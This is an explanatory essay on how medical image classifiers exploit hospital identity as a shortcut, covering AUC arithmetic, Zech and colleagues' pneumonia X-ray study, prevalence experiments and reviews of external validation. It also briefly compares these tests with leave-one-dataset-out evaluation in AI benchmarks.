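# Hospital-identity shortcuts in clinical image classifiers, and whether leave-one-dataset-out evaluation of AI has the same flaw

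## External validation, shortcuts and the arithmetic of site identity

A clinical image classifier takes a medical image, such as a chest X-ray or a scanned tissue slide, and returns a score for how likely the patient is to have a particular disease. Developers often train classifiers on past images from several hospitals, which differ in their scanners, the markers technicians place in the frame and how sick their patients are. A classifier can learn these differences along with the signs of disease. If pneumonia is common at one hospital and rare at another, a classifier that can tell which hospital produced an X-ray can guess fairly well whether the patient has pneumonia while ignoring the lungs. This shortcut also works on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, so it raises the classifier's score on an ordinary test, but it is useless at a third hospital.

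The usual safeguard against hospital-identity shortcuts is to test the classifier at a hospital that supplied none of the training images. Researchers who evaluate AI systems outside medicine use a similar test, in which they train a model on all but one of several datasets and test it on the one left out. Both tests assume that a model cannot benefit from recognizing a source if none of its training data came from there.

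### Training, testing and leaving a source out

Most image classifiers today are neural networks, long chains of calculations with millions of adjustable numbers. In training, developers supply images with labels (positive if the patient has the disease, negative if not), and an algorithm adjusts the numbers until the network's scores fit the labels. Nobody specifies what the disease looks like, so the learned rule can include anything in the images that correlates with the label.

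A network can fit its training images so closely that its score on them means little, so developers hold some images back. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, describe the common workflow, in which developers fit the network's parameters on a training set, monitor progress on a validation set, and leave a test set untouched until training is over. (Clinical researchers use "validation" for the test itself, which causes some confusion.) A random split assigns images to these sets by chance.

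The most common metric in this field is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A random split protects against overfitting, which means fitting accidental quirks of the training examples. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, showed how large that effect can be. They used data on 20,207 injured patients to repeatedly build a model to predict death within 28 days, with four real predictors and ten columns of noise. The model had an AUC of 0.815 when built on all the patients. When it was built on small samples and scored on those same samples, its AUC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1. The exaggeration nearly vanished with very large samples.

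Site shortcuts behave differently from overfitting. A site is the hospital, department or scanner group that an image comes from, and a random split puts images from every site in both the training and test sets. This makes the test internal, because it uses new examples from the same sites as the training data. Collins and colleagues object to calling such a test set independent, since both sets come from one source even when no patient appears in both. More data helps against overfitting, but ten times as many X-rays from the same two hospitals would leave the hospital exactly as good a clue as before.

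External validation tests a model on examples from a site that supplied no training data. Multi-site evaluation is easily mistaken for it, but does not qualify if the test patients come from the same hospitals as the training data. *ARMD-Predict* (2026), a study of models that predict antibiotic resistance before the laboratory culture is ready, pooled the records of four hospitals and reached a median AUC of 0.765 across 28 combinations of antibiotic and hospital. The test patients were new, but their hospitals had also supplied training data, and the study states explicitly that these figures do not measure transfer to a hospital absent from training.

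When developers have several sources they can rotate the one they leave out. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation (LODO) trains on all datasets but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset in turn. In symbols, for datasets D₁ to D_K, the score for dataset i is

LODOᵢ = Metric(classifier trained on every dataset except Dᵢ, tested on Dᵢ),

which is how Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, defines it for detectors of malicious prompts to language models. In such AI benchmarks the source dataset takes the place of the hospital. Medicine has had the same design for some time under the name of internal-external cross-validation. Collins and colleagues give the example of a model for deterioration in covid-19 patients, which its developers built on 74,944 people from nine regions of the UK and checked by leaving out one region at a time. The AUC stayed between 0.75 and 0.77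 everywhere. That is about as reassuring as such a result gets, though all nine regions belong to one country and the test covers one disease in one period.

The held-out gap is the internal score minus the score on the left-out site or dataset. Neither a large gap nor a small one reliably shows whether the model uses a shortcut.

### Confounding by site

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the data at hand but is not what the task is about. Researchers had already described the problem as "dataset bias" and the "Clever Hans effect" before Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) brought this work together in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. Their simplest example is a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on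 new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned location. A rule based on shape would also have fitted the training pictures, as would a count of white pixels, since the moons were smaller, so no test on similar pictures can show which of the three rules a network has learned.

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that does well on data like the training data and badly on data that differ systematically. This definition is a little too narrow for clinical work, because some of the clues a classifier can exploit also help at other hospitals. John Zech's essay *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* gives the example of portable X-ray machines, which hospitals bring to the bedside of patients too sick to get up. Because doctors everywhere do this, a classifier that reacts to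 the signs of a portable machine would keep some of its advantage at a new hospital, even though it still would not be reading the lungs.

The hospital shortcut has a simple causal structure, with three links between the site, the disease and the image.

- Disease → image. Pneumonia puts pale patches in the lung. The classifier has to work backwards along this arrow, from the effect to the cause, and Castro and colleagues call such tasks anticausal for that reason.
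- Site → image. The scanner, the file compression, the staining of a tissue slide or a metal marker in the corner all leave traces that reveal the site and are not signs of the disease. Together they form the site signature.
- Site — disease. This link has no arrowhead. A hospital does not give its patients pneumonia by owning a certain scanner, but a hospital with large inpatient wards receives sicker people, so its prevalence, the share of its examples that are positive, is higher.

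A classifier can predict the label from an image in two ways. It can detect signs of the disease, or it can recognise the site and use the prevalence there. Training optimises only the fit to the labels, so it does not favour the first way over the second. This situation is called confounding by site. Site is correlated with both the input features and the label, so recognising the site helps to predict the label.

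*CIV-DG* (2026), a method for training classifiers that work across hospitals, builds on much the same diagram, in which the choice of hospital affects the image through artefacts but has no causal effect on the diagnosis. That last assumption is sometimes false. Collins and colleagues list local differences in how hospitals define an outcome among the reasons why performance varies across hospitals. If one radiology department writes "pneumonia" at the first suspicion and another waits for certainty, they will record different prevalences even with identical patients. Recognising the department would then help to predict the recorded diagnosis, which may differ from the patient's actual condition.

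The second route stops working at a new hospital, but other things change there as well. Castro and colleagues distinguish changes in how a site makes its images (acquisition shift), who the patients are (population shift) and how common the disease is (prevalence shift). In one of their examples, a network is trained to outline brain tumours on scans from a powerful research machine, mostly of older patients, and is then used on scans from ordinary clinical machines with a different age mix. Image quality, brain anatomy and the frequency of tumour types all change together. Any of these changes could lower the network's performance, even if it used no site shortcut.

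### What site identity is worth in AUC

The benefit of knowing the site can be worked out exactly. Take two sites, A with the higher prevalence and B with the lower.

| | Site A | Site B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Negative | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Prevalence | 40% | 10% | 25% |

Now imagine a classifier that receives no image at all, only the name of the site. It gives every patient from A the same score and every patient from B the same lower score. Let p be the share of all positives that come from A, and q the share of all negatives that come from A. Draw one positive and one negative at random. With probability p(1 − q) the positive comes from A and the negative from B, and the classifier ranks them correctly. With probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) both come from the same site, which produces a tie. In the remaining pairs the positive comes from B and the negative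 from A, and the ranking is wrong. A tie earns half a point, the usual convention, which *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) sets out as a formula. So

AUC = p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = (1 + p − q)/2.

In the table, p is 80/100 = 0.8 and q is 120/300 = 0.4, which gives an AUC of 0.70. Counting pairs gives the same result. Of the 100 × 300 = 30,000 pairs of a positive and a negative, the classifier ranks 14,400 correctly and 2,400 incorrectly, and ties on 13,200. Counting each tie as half correct gives 14,400 + 6,600 = 21,000, or 70%. Anyone who did not know how the score arose would mistake it for modest diagnostic skill.

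The AUC depends only on the difference between p and q. If A has 80 positives and 240 negatives while B has 20 and 60, A is four times as large, but prevalence is 25% at both. Then p and q are both 0.8 and the AUC is 0.5, so knowing the site doesn't help predict the label. Under complete confounding, every positive comes from one source and every negative from another. Then p is 1, q is 0, and a program that had learned only to tell the two sources apart would get a perfect AUC of 1.0.

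Real data can come close to that extreme. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports that ranking chest X-rays by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia.

All these figures are pooled AUCs, computed over all sites. Within-site AUC compares positives and negatives from the same site, and the gain disappears. The site-only classifier gives every patient at A the same score, so every pair ties and the AUC is 0.5. The same happens at B. Site identity can raise the pooled AUC only through pairs whose positive and negative come from different sites, which make up 16,800 of the 30,000 pairs in the example.

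A more realistic example is a classifier with some ability to detect disease. Suppose it ranks patients with an AUC of 0.75 within each hospital, but also places every image from A above every image from B. It scores 9,900 points on the 13,200 same-site pairs and 14,400 on the mixed pairs, so its pooled AUC is 24,300/30,000, or 0.81. At a third hospital where it detects the disease equally well, its AUC is 0.75. The held-out gap is 0.06 even though its ability to detect disease has not changed. The gap arises because the internal score includes mixed pairs, while the external score comes from a single site and includes only same-site pairs.

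van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, argued for within-site scores on practical grounds. A doctor deciding whom to treat chooses among the patients of one centre, so a model's ability to rank patients across centres is of little use to her. They predicted deaths after brain injury for 2,081 patients in 35 European centres. The overall figure (a version of the AUC that takes account of survival time) was 0.80. The average within centres was 0.77 by their preferred method, but simpler ways of averaging gave anything from 0.75 to 0.84, because a few large centres could dominate the result. For a new centre the plausible range ran from 0.60 to 0.95.

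Their model gave every patient the same centre effect, so the centre's name could not have raised the pooled score. Patients at some centres may have been worse off, in ways that age and injury severity legitimately captured. A pooled score above the within-site score is therefore a reason to look for a site shortcut, but it doesn't prove that there is one.

*ARMD-Predict* compared a pooled model that received the hospital's name with one that did not, and the median difference in AUC was below 0.001. It computed each AUC within a single hospital, where adding the same amount to every patient's score doesn't change their ranking. The name could therefore have improved the AUC only by changing how the model weighted other information, and evidently it changed that very little. Some clinical studies now routinely adjust for location. *Prospective validation of imaging and serum diagnostic biomarkers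 of steatohepatitis and fibrosis*, a multi-country study of tests for fatty-liver disease, reports country-adjusted AUCs because the share of patients with the condition may differ between countries.

Within-site AUC requires at least one positive and one negative example from the same site, so it is undefined for a single-class dataset, whose examples all carry the same label. Confounding is worst in these datasets because, as Fomin points out, any feature that identifies the dataset also determines the label.

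### Two conditions for a site shortcut

A classifier can learn a site shortcut only if the site is recognisable from the input and correlates with the label in the training data.

Researchers check the first condition by training a dataset-identity classifier to name the site or dataset that an example came from. If it succeeds, a site signature exists. It usually succeeds, and the signature is hard to remove. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) finds that site is readable from the features of brain-scan networks even before their main round of training. It also cites earlier work on harmonisation, the statistical adjustment of measurements from different scanners, in which a simple classifier could still identify the site after researchers had equalised the average and spread of each measurement across sites. In the brain-scan study, "site" covers the people each centre recruited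 as well as the machine and its settings, so some of the signature may reflect real anatomy, and erasing all of it could remove useful information.

The second condition is easier to manipulate. *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection* (2026) applied the site-only calculation to collections of voice recordings. Knowing only which collection a recording came from gave an AUC of 0.697, almost the same as in the two-hospital example. Dropping speakers until every collection had a prevalence of 0.19 reduced this AUC to 0.501. It also reduced the gap between pooled and held-out scores, from 0.113 to −0.032 for a classifier using standard acoustic measurements and from 0.206 to 0.023 for one using a pretrained speech network. Dropping a similar number of speakers without changing the prevalences moved the gaps by about 0.01 or less, so the smaller sample was not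 the cause. The uncertainty intervals are wide, and for the speech network they are compatible with a remaining gap of 0.115. Still, this is close to a direct demonstration that unequal prevalence produced most of the gap.

A classifier that can identify which dataset an image came from does not by itself prove that a diagnostic model uses a shortcut. *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2022) examined this using patients' age instead of site. The researchers trained chest X-ray classifiers to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, on data in which age and effusion were either unrelated or strongly related. They then selected classifiers from both groups whose internal features predicted age about equally well, to within roughly nine years. Performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of the patient's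 age where age and disease were unrelated in training, and by 47% where they were related. Since both groups encoded age about equally well, only the correlation in the training data made that information harmful. The correlation also raised the average AUC slightly, from 0.882 in the original data to 0.901, so anyone selecting models on the internal score would have preferred the worse ones.

Recognisability and correlation make a shortcut possible but do not guarantee one. Brown and colleagues also studied a skin-disease classifier, using data in which acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than the rest. The network encoded age strongly and missed more acne in older people. Yet when the researchers varied how much age information the network encoded, the disparity did not change systematically, and they concluded that something other than a shortcut caused it. Determining whether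 a given classifier uses a shortcut requires an intervention, such as equalising prevalence or removing the signal, and measuring how the score changes.

Leaving out a source removes the benefit of having learned that source's prevalence, but it usually also changes the equipment, the patients and the labelling, and clues like the portable X-ray machine may still work in the left-out source. In the preprint of their pneumonia study, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), Zech and colleagues accept that external performance can be better than internal as well as worse, for instance when the outside hospital's images are clear-cut examples with carefully checked labels. A fall in the score might therefore reflect a lost shortcut or just a harder set of patients, and a steady score might reflect real skill or a shortcut that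 both sources share.

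## Pneumonia on chest X-rays from three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues published their pneumonia study in 2018, and knew of no earlier work testing whether neural networks that read X-rays stay accurate at hospitals outside the training data. They gathered 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and the Indiana University Network for Patient Care.

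| | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 112,120 | 42,396 | 3,807 |
| Patients | 30,805 | 12,904 | 3,683 |
| Average age | 46.9 | 63.2 | 49.6 |
| X-rays positive for pneumonia | 1,353 (1.2%) | 14,515 (34.2%) | 39 (1.0%) |
| Source of the labels | software applying handwritten rules to reports | software trained on 405 hand-labelled reports | people reading the reports |

Mount Sinai's pneumonia prevalence is almost thirty times that of the other two hospital systems, and the researchers offer two reasons. Most of its X-rays were taken at inpatients' bedsides with portable machines, while all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. Mount Sinai's labelling was also broader, counting an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia even as a possibility. In a check on 122 held-out reports, the labelling software missed 7 of the 41 positive reports and wrongly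 flagged 7 of the other 81. These errors don't explain the high prevalence, because a third of those reports were also positive when labelled by hand.

The researchers trained three networks of the same design, one on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. All three had been pretrained to classify everyday photographs. The researchers shrank the X-rays to 224 by 224 pixels. At both NIH and Mount Sinai, they used 70% of patients for training, 10% to decide when to stop training and 20% for testing. They used all the Indiana images for external testing.

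### The pooled score and its parts

The table gives the AUC of each network on each test set.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test and 0.815 at Indiana, a held-out gap of 0.116. But it scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on NIH's, both lower than its Indiana score. So it is the high pooled score that needs explaining, rather than a loss of skill at Indiana.

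Much of the explanation is that knowing the hospital helps predict pneumonia. Ranking the pooled test images by hospital alone gives the AUC of 0.861 mentioned earlier. The formula (1 + p − q)/2 gives a similar 0.857, since Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 of the 15,868 positives (p = 0.915) and 27,881 of the 138,648 negatives (q = 0.201). The small difference arises because these counts cover the full data, while the 0.861 comes from the test images alone. The published error rates imply that about 36% of Mount Sinai's test images were positive, slightly more than in the full data, and with that prevalence the formula gives 0.860.

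The same arithmetic can rebuild the 0.931. Of all the pairs of a positive and a negative in the pooled test, about 18% lie within Mount Sinai and 7% within NIH. Another 74% set a Mount Sinai positive against an NIH negative, and the remaining 2% are the reverse. Suppose the network placed every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. It would rank all of the 74% correctly and all of the 2% incorrectly, and inside each hospital it would do as well as the table shows. With one more decimal place in the shares, that adds up to

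0.737 + 0.182 × 0.805 + 0.065 × 0.733 = 0.931,

which is the published score.

The match is striking, but it doesn't prove that the network sorted the images so strictly, since other rankings could produce the same total. The Mount Sinai network, in the middle row of the table, was trained without any NIH images, so it could not have learned that pneumonia is rare there. Yet it also scored higher on the pooled test (0.862) than inside either hospital (0.802 and 0.717). Solving the sum for the mixed pairs shows that it ranked about 89% of them correctly, against 79% for the NIH network and 98% for the one trained on both. Perhaps the Mount Sinai patients looked sicker, or a bedside X-ray resembles pneumonia in some way the network detected. Either would raise the pooled score even if the network had not learned the two prevalences.

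In a screening programme, the difference shows up as false alarms. Zech and colleagues set the cut-off on each test set so that the network caught about 95% of the pneumonias. The jointly trained network then correctly cleared 71% of the negative X-rays in the pooled test, but only 45% at Mount Sinai, 23% at NIH and 23% at Indiana. A hospital like Indiana that relied on the pooled figure would expect false alarms on about three in ten negative X-rays and get them on nearly eight in ten. The same would be true of NIH, even though it had supplied training data.

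### How the images reveal the hospital

Zech and colleagues trained a network only to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. On test images, it was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 from NIH (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%) and 737 of 771 from Indiana (95.6%).

One clue to the hospital was a small metal token that technicians lay in the corner of the field of view to mark the patient's left or right side. It looked different at different hospitals. Covering the token would probably not have helped much. The researchers divided each image into a grid of 49 regions and calculated how confidently the network could name the hospital from each one. In 100 NIH images, an average of 36 regions were each enough to name the hospital with at least 95% certainty, and no image had fewer than 21. The corners contributed most. This probably overstates how widely the clues were spread,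 because each region in the network's final layer also draws on the surrounding parts of the image, so one token can affect several regions. Still, the researchers suspect there are subtler clues too, such as differences in how hospitals take, process or compress their images.

More recent studies confirm that such traces are common. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) used the computer-vision test "Name That Dataset", in which a model identifies the collection an image came from, and found dataset bias in large, carefully curated public X-ray collections. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, used only X-rays taken in the standard back-to-front view, which removes one obvious difference between collections. Their classifier could still tell four public collections apart with near-perfect accuracy.

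Zech and colleagues also found that a network could identify departments within a single hospital. Among Mount Sinai's portable X-rays, it correctly separated all 5,805 inpatient ward images from all 449 emergency department images. The researchers found the reason only when they looked through the images by hand. The wards used Konica Minolta machines, while the emergency department used Fujifilm machines, whose images the hospital stored with distinctive text and inverted colours, so that air looked white. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

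This meets both conditions for a shortcut, but the shortcut would barely have helped a classifier here, because more than nine in ten of these portable X-rays came from the wards and the two prevalences are not far apart. With the study's counts, the formula gives an AUC of 0.51 for a classifier that uses only the department. The shortcut could help much more at a hospital that pooled equal numbers of images from intensive care and an outpatient clinic, and a within-site AUC would not reveal it, because the shortcut works inside the site. A network built for a single hospital can therefore be confounded too.

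### Changing only the prevalence

The main results allow five comparisons between an internal test and an external one. The score fell significantly in three of them: from NIH to Mount Sinai (0.750 to 0.695), from Mount Sinai to NIH (0.802 to 0.717), and from the pooled test to Indiana (0.931 to 0.815). A hospital shortcut cannot explain the first two falls, because each network was trained on images from a single hospital, and recognising that hospital would not have helped to sort them. Those falls must have some other cause, such as different patients, machines or labelling rules, or shortcuts inside the training hospital. The third fall could come from any of these or from a hospital shortcut.

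The researchers built five artificial cohorts to isolate the effect of prevalence. Each had 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai, and 5% of the 20,000 were positive. Only the division of the positives between the hospitals changed. In the balanced cohort each hospital had 500, while in the most skewed ones 990 came from one hospital and 10 from the other. The researchers also made prevalence equal in men and women. They trained a new network on each cohort, then tested it on unused images with the same division of positives and on the Indiana images.

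The internal and Indiana scores below come from Zech and colleagues. The site-only scores come from applying the formula to the cohort's make-up. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Prevalence at NIH / Mount Sinai | Site-only AUC | Internal AUC | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.758 | 0.849 (0.826–0.871) | 0.683 (0.591–0.775) |
| 9% / 1% | 0.711 | 0.807 (0.778–0.836) | 0.703 (0.616–0.790) |
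| 5% / 5% | 0.500 | 0.739 (0.707–0.772) | 0.732 (0.645–0.819) |
| 1% / 9% | 0.711 | 0.860 (0.839–0.882) | 0.650 (0.548–0.752) |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.758 | 0.899 (0.885–0.914) | 0.641 (0.552–0.730) |

The internal score rises with the skew, whichever hospital has more pneumonia. If something specific to Mount Sinai were the cause, such as more obvious cases, the score should have risen when the positives moved there and fallen when they moved to NIH. The size of the rise also fits the hospital-identity explanation. Combining the jointly trained network's earlier scores within each hospital with a perfect ranking of one hospital above the other predicts an AUC of 0.90 for the cohort most skewed towards Mount Sinai, and the network scored 0.899. For the cohort most skewed towards NIH, the prediction is 0.87 and the score was 0.849. Scores are higher when the skew is towards Mount Sinai because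 most pairs of a positive and a negative patient from the same hospital then come from Mount Sinai, where the network was better at ranking patients.

The balanced cohort makes a causal reading possible. When its network was tested on images from Indiana instead of NIH and Mount Sinai, the patients, machines and labelling all changed, and its AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.732. Those changes were present in all five comparisons, so they cannot explain why the gap grew from 0.007 in the balanced cohort to 0.258 in the most skewed one. The researchers had altered the link between hospital and disease while leaving the hospitals' scanners and labelling rules as they were. In the natural comparison, all of these factors changed at once, so more data would not have separated their effects.

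The experiment is strong evidence that unequal prevalence inflates the internal score, but only suggestive evidence that the shortcut also makes the networks worse at detecting pneumonia at an external hospital. All four skewed networks scored lower at Indiana than the balanced one, by between 0.03 and 0.09. But the intervals overlap heavily, and the published significance tests compare each network's internal score with its own external score, not the Indiana scores with one another. The sampling also changed which pneumonias the networks were trained on. In the cohort most skewed towards Mount Sinai, 99% of the positives came from that hospital, where patients were very sick and pneumonia was labelled generously. Training on those cases may be poor preparation for Indiana's outpatients. The networks trained mostly on NIH pneumonias lost less at Indiana, as one would expect if this mattered,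 though the difference could easily be chance.

### The limits of the Indiana test

Indiana had only 39 positive X-rays, so moving one of them from the bottom of the ranking to the top would raise the AUC by 1/39, or about 0.026. The jointly trained network had the highest AUC of the three networks at Indiana, 0.815 (interval 0.745 to 0.885), but the networks' intervals overlap too much to say that training on two hospitals helped.

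The same uncertainty affects the two comparisons without a significant fall. At Indiana, the NIH network dropped from 0.750 to 0.725 and the Mount Sinai network from 0.802 to 0.756. The abstract calls the single-hospital networks' performance there "equivalent", which is too generous because the interval for the Mount Sinai network runs from 0.674 to 0.838. That range is consistent with a loss of more than 0.12 as well as a small gain. The researchers say they may have missed some real falls because the number of cases was small.

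The three hospitals' pneumonia labels also did not mean quite the same thing. A network trained on Mount Sinai's labels learned to flag X-rays on which a radiologist might mention pneumonia, but at Indiana it was scored against stricter labels. Part of any fall in score between hospitals may therefore come from the difference in labels. Clearer cases and more careful labels can also raise an external score, as Zech and colleagues acknowledge.

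They also point to chest tubes, which, like the signs of a portable machine, could remain useful to a network as a clue in an external test. Doctors insert a tube to treat a collapsed lung, so many of the NIH images labelled with a collapsed lung also show a tube. A network that had learned to look for the tube might miss the patients who need the diagnosis, such as those in an emergency department who have not yet been treated.

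The researchers did not fix an analysis plan in advance, and they added the ranking by hospital alone only after an outside review. This is a reason not to rely on the finer differences between networks, but it casts little doubt on the cohort experiment, where the effect on internal scores is large and appears in both directions.

### How often external scores fall

Pneumonia was an extreme case because the prevalences were so far apart. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) covered 83 studies, published between 2015 and April 2021, that tested a total of 86 algorithms both internally and externally. The external score was lower for 70 algorithms (81%), by at least 0.05 for 42 (49%) and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%). Scores therefore usually fall in external tests, but not usually by a large amount. Ridley's *How generalizable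 are radiology AI algorithms?* gives a fuller breakdown, in which 46.5% of the algorithms changed by less than 0.05 in either direction and nearly 5% improved by at least that much.

Yu and colleagues found no study characteristic that was significantly associated with the size of the change, not even the size of the training data or the number of institutions that supplied it. They also distrusted the improvements. Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* quotes their warning that an external set may consist of unusually clear cases, or contain markers or text that give away the diagnosis. The algorithm with the largest gain in their review was externally tested on a public collection of breast ultrasound images, which its developers described as very straightforward examples.

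Other reviews differ on the size of the typical fall, largely because they select different studies. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a review with 77 usable comparisons, found an average drop of 6%, with a range from a 4% improvement to a 44% reduction. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) put the median fall in AUC at about 0.03. Only six studies met its criteria, all on CT or MRI scans, and only four of those reported an AUC for both tests. *A Systematic Review of Cross-Population Shifts in Medical Imaging Analysis* (Musa, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reports losses of 10–25% on unseen populations across 50 studies. It included only studies that explicitly address differences between populations, which are likely to be the ones where researchers had found a problem. Its figure is therefore better read as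 the size of the loss when one occurs than as the loss for a typical classifier.

A classifier's practical performance can also fall more than a small drop in AUC suggests. In one of the six studies that Suleman and colleagues reviewed, a network for detecting neck fractures was tested on older trauma patients. It caught 86% of the fractures, about the same as before, but the share of uninjured patients it correctly cleared fell from 94% to 70%.

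Rafferty and Rajan found the largest falls. They trained seven network designs on each of four public X-ray datasets and tested every network on all four. One design, trained on the same NIH collection that Zech and colleagues had used, had an average AUC of 0.921 on new NIH images, 0.723 on images from a Spanish hospital, 0.652 on images from a Boston hospital and 0.516, hardly better than guessing, on images from Stanford. The exact figures deserve some caution. One network trained on Stanford's images scored 0.590 on the Spanish dataset, while another scored 0.880, higher than its 0.816 at Stanford. The averages also give equal weight to every diagnosis, and the Spanish data had only 48 collapsed lungs, of which about five would have been in the test set. Each network had trained on a single dataset, so these falls, like the two between NIH and Mount Sinai, cannot be due to networks learning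 which datasets contain more disease.

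## Adding a second hospital to the training data

An obvious remedy for a network that does badly at a second hospital is to train it on that hospital's images as well. In *When More is Less* (2023), Compton, Zhang and colleagues tested this remedy on the four public X-ray collections that Rafferty and Rajan later used, from a Boston hospital, Stanford, NIH and a Spanish hospital. They trained separate networks for nine labels: seven diseases, "any of these diseases" and "no finding". Label prevalence differs widely between the collections, and none has the highest prevalence for every label.

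| | Boston | Stanford | NIH | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 243,000 | 192,000 | 113,000 | 100,000 |
| Pneumonia | 6.8% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| Enlarged heart | 17.1% | 12.4% | 2.5% | 9.2% |
| Fluid in the lungs (oedema) | 11.8% | 26.0% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| Collapsed lung | 4.2% | 9.3% | 4.7% | 0.3% |

For each of nine labels, the researchers trained one network on images from a base hospital and another on images from that hospital and a second one, then tested both networks on new images from both hospitals. They did this for all 12 possible pairs of base and second hospital, for a total of 108 settings. The added images came from the same hospital as the external test images, which is about the best case for adding data, but performance on the researchers' measure still fell in 47 settings (43%).

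A larger training set usually helps by itself, so the researchers repeated the comparison with the combined set cut to the size of the base hospital's. Performance then fell in 51% of settings, so swapping some of the base hospital's images for images from the other test hospital was about as likely to hurt as to help.

### Worst-group accuracy

These figures are based on worst-group accuracy. Compton and colleagues made four groups, one for each combination of hospital and label (positive or negative). They calculated the share of correct answers in each group and kept only the lowest.

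They avoided AUC because it can miss a failure that is confined to one hospital. The hospital shortcut raises pooled AUC and may not change within-site AUC at all. But doctors act on a cut-off, and a network that adds the same amount to every score from one hospital pushes more of that hospital's patients over the cut-off. One of Rafferty and Rajan's networks, trained on NIH images, had an average AUC of 0.914 on new NIH images and 0.882 on the Spanish ones. With the cut-offs chosen at NIH, however, the share of negatives it correctly cleared fell from 0.755 on the NIH images to 0.175 on the Spanish ones.

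Worst-group accuracy depends on where the cut-off is placed as well as on how well a network distinguishes X-rays with and without the disease. The median for pneumonia was only 0.16, whereas tossing a coin would give about 0.5 in every group. These networks were trained on data with few pneumonia cases and probably classified very few X-rays as positive. Some of the 47 declines may therefore be due to a badly placed cut-off, which a hospital could correct without retraining the network.

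### The shortcut group and the leftover group

Compton and colleagues looked for the cause by checking which patients the networks got wrong. In the earlier example, hospital A has 80 positives and 120 negatives, and hospital B has 20 positives and 180 negatives. The crude rule "diseased if from A, healthy if from B" is right about the positives at A and the negatives at B, whom the researchers call the shortcut group. It is wrong about everyone else, the leftover group.

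Suppose a network trained on hospital A alone correctly classifies 75% of patients in every group. After training on both hospitals, it becomes more likely to predict "diseased" for images from A and "healthy" for images from B. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Patients | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut group: positives at A | 80 | 60 (75%) | 72 (90%) |
| Shortcut group: negatives at B | 180 | 135 (75%) | 162 (90%) |
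| Leftover group: negatives at A | 120 | 90 (75%) | 72 (60%) |
| Leftover group: positives at B | 20 | 15 (75%) | 10 (50%) |
| All | 400 | 300 (75%) | 316 (79%) |

Overall accuracy rises from 75% to 79%, but worst-group accuracy falls from 75% to 50%. Accuracy falls most for the few ill patients at the hospital where illness is rare.

Training rewards this reliance on hospital identity because it improves calibration. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) points out that a well-calibrated network, whose stated probabilities match real frequencies, has to start from a different prevalence for each group it can recognise. If an X-ray shows a patch that is three times as common in diseased patients as in healthy ones, the odds of disease at A start at 2 to 3 and rise to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. At B they start at 1 to 9 and rise to 1 to 3, or 25%. With a cut-off at 50%,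 the network classifies the same X-ray as diseased at A and healthy at B. Both probabilities are correct as long as the prevalence at each hospital stays the same.

Getting better at reading the lungs should not make a classifier less accurate for any group, so Compton and colleagues treat a gain in the shortcut group combined with a loss in the leftover group as the sign of a hospital shortcut. They found this pattern in 37 of the 47 settings that got worse (79%). It is better evidence than the fall in worst-group accuracy, because a shift of the cut-off alone would change accuracy in one direction for positives at both hospitals and in the other for negatives, giving each group one gain and one loss. Such a shift could still produce the pattern occasionally, but probably not in 79% of these settings.

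The worst-off patients were in the leftover group in 44 of the 47 settings, but also in 48 of the 61 settings where the second hospital helped, so the first figure is weaker evidence than it seems. A hospital with few positives provides few examples to learn from, and its positives might fare worst for that reason alone.

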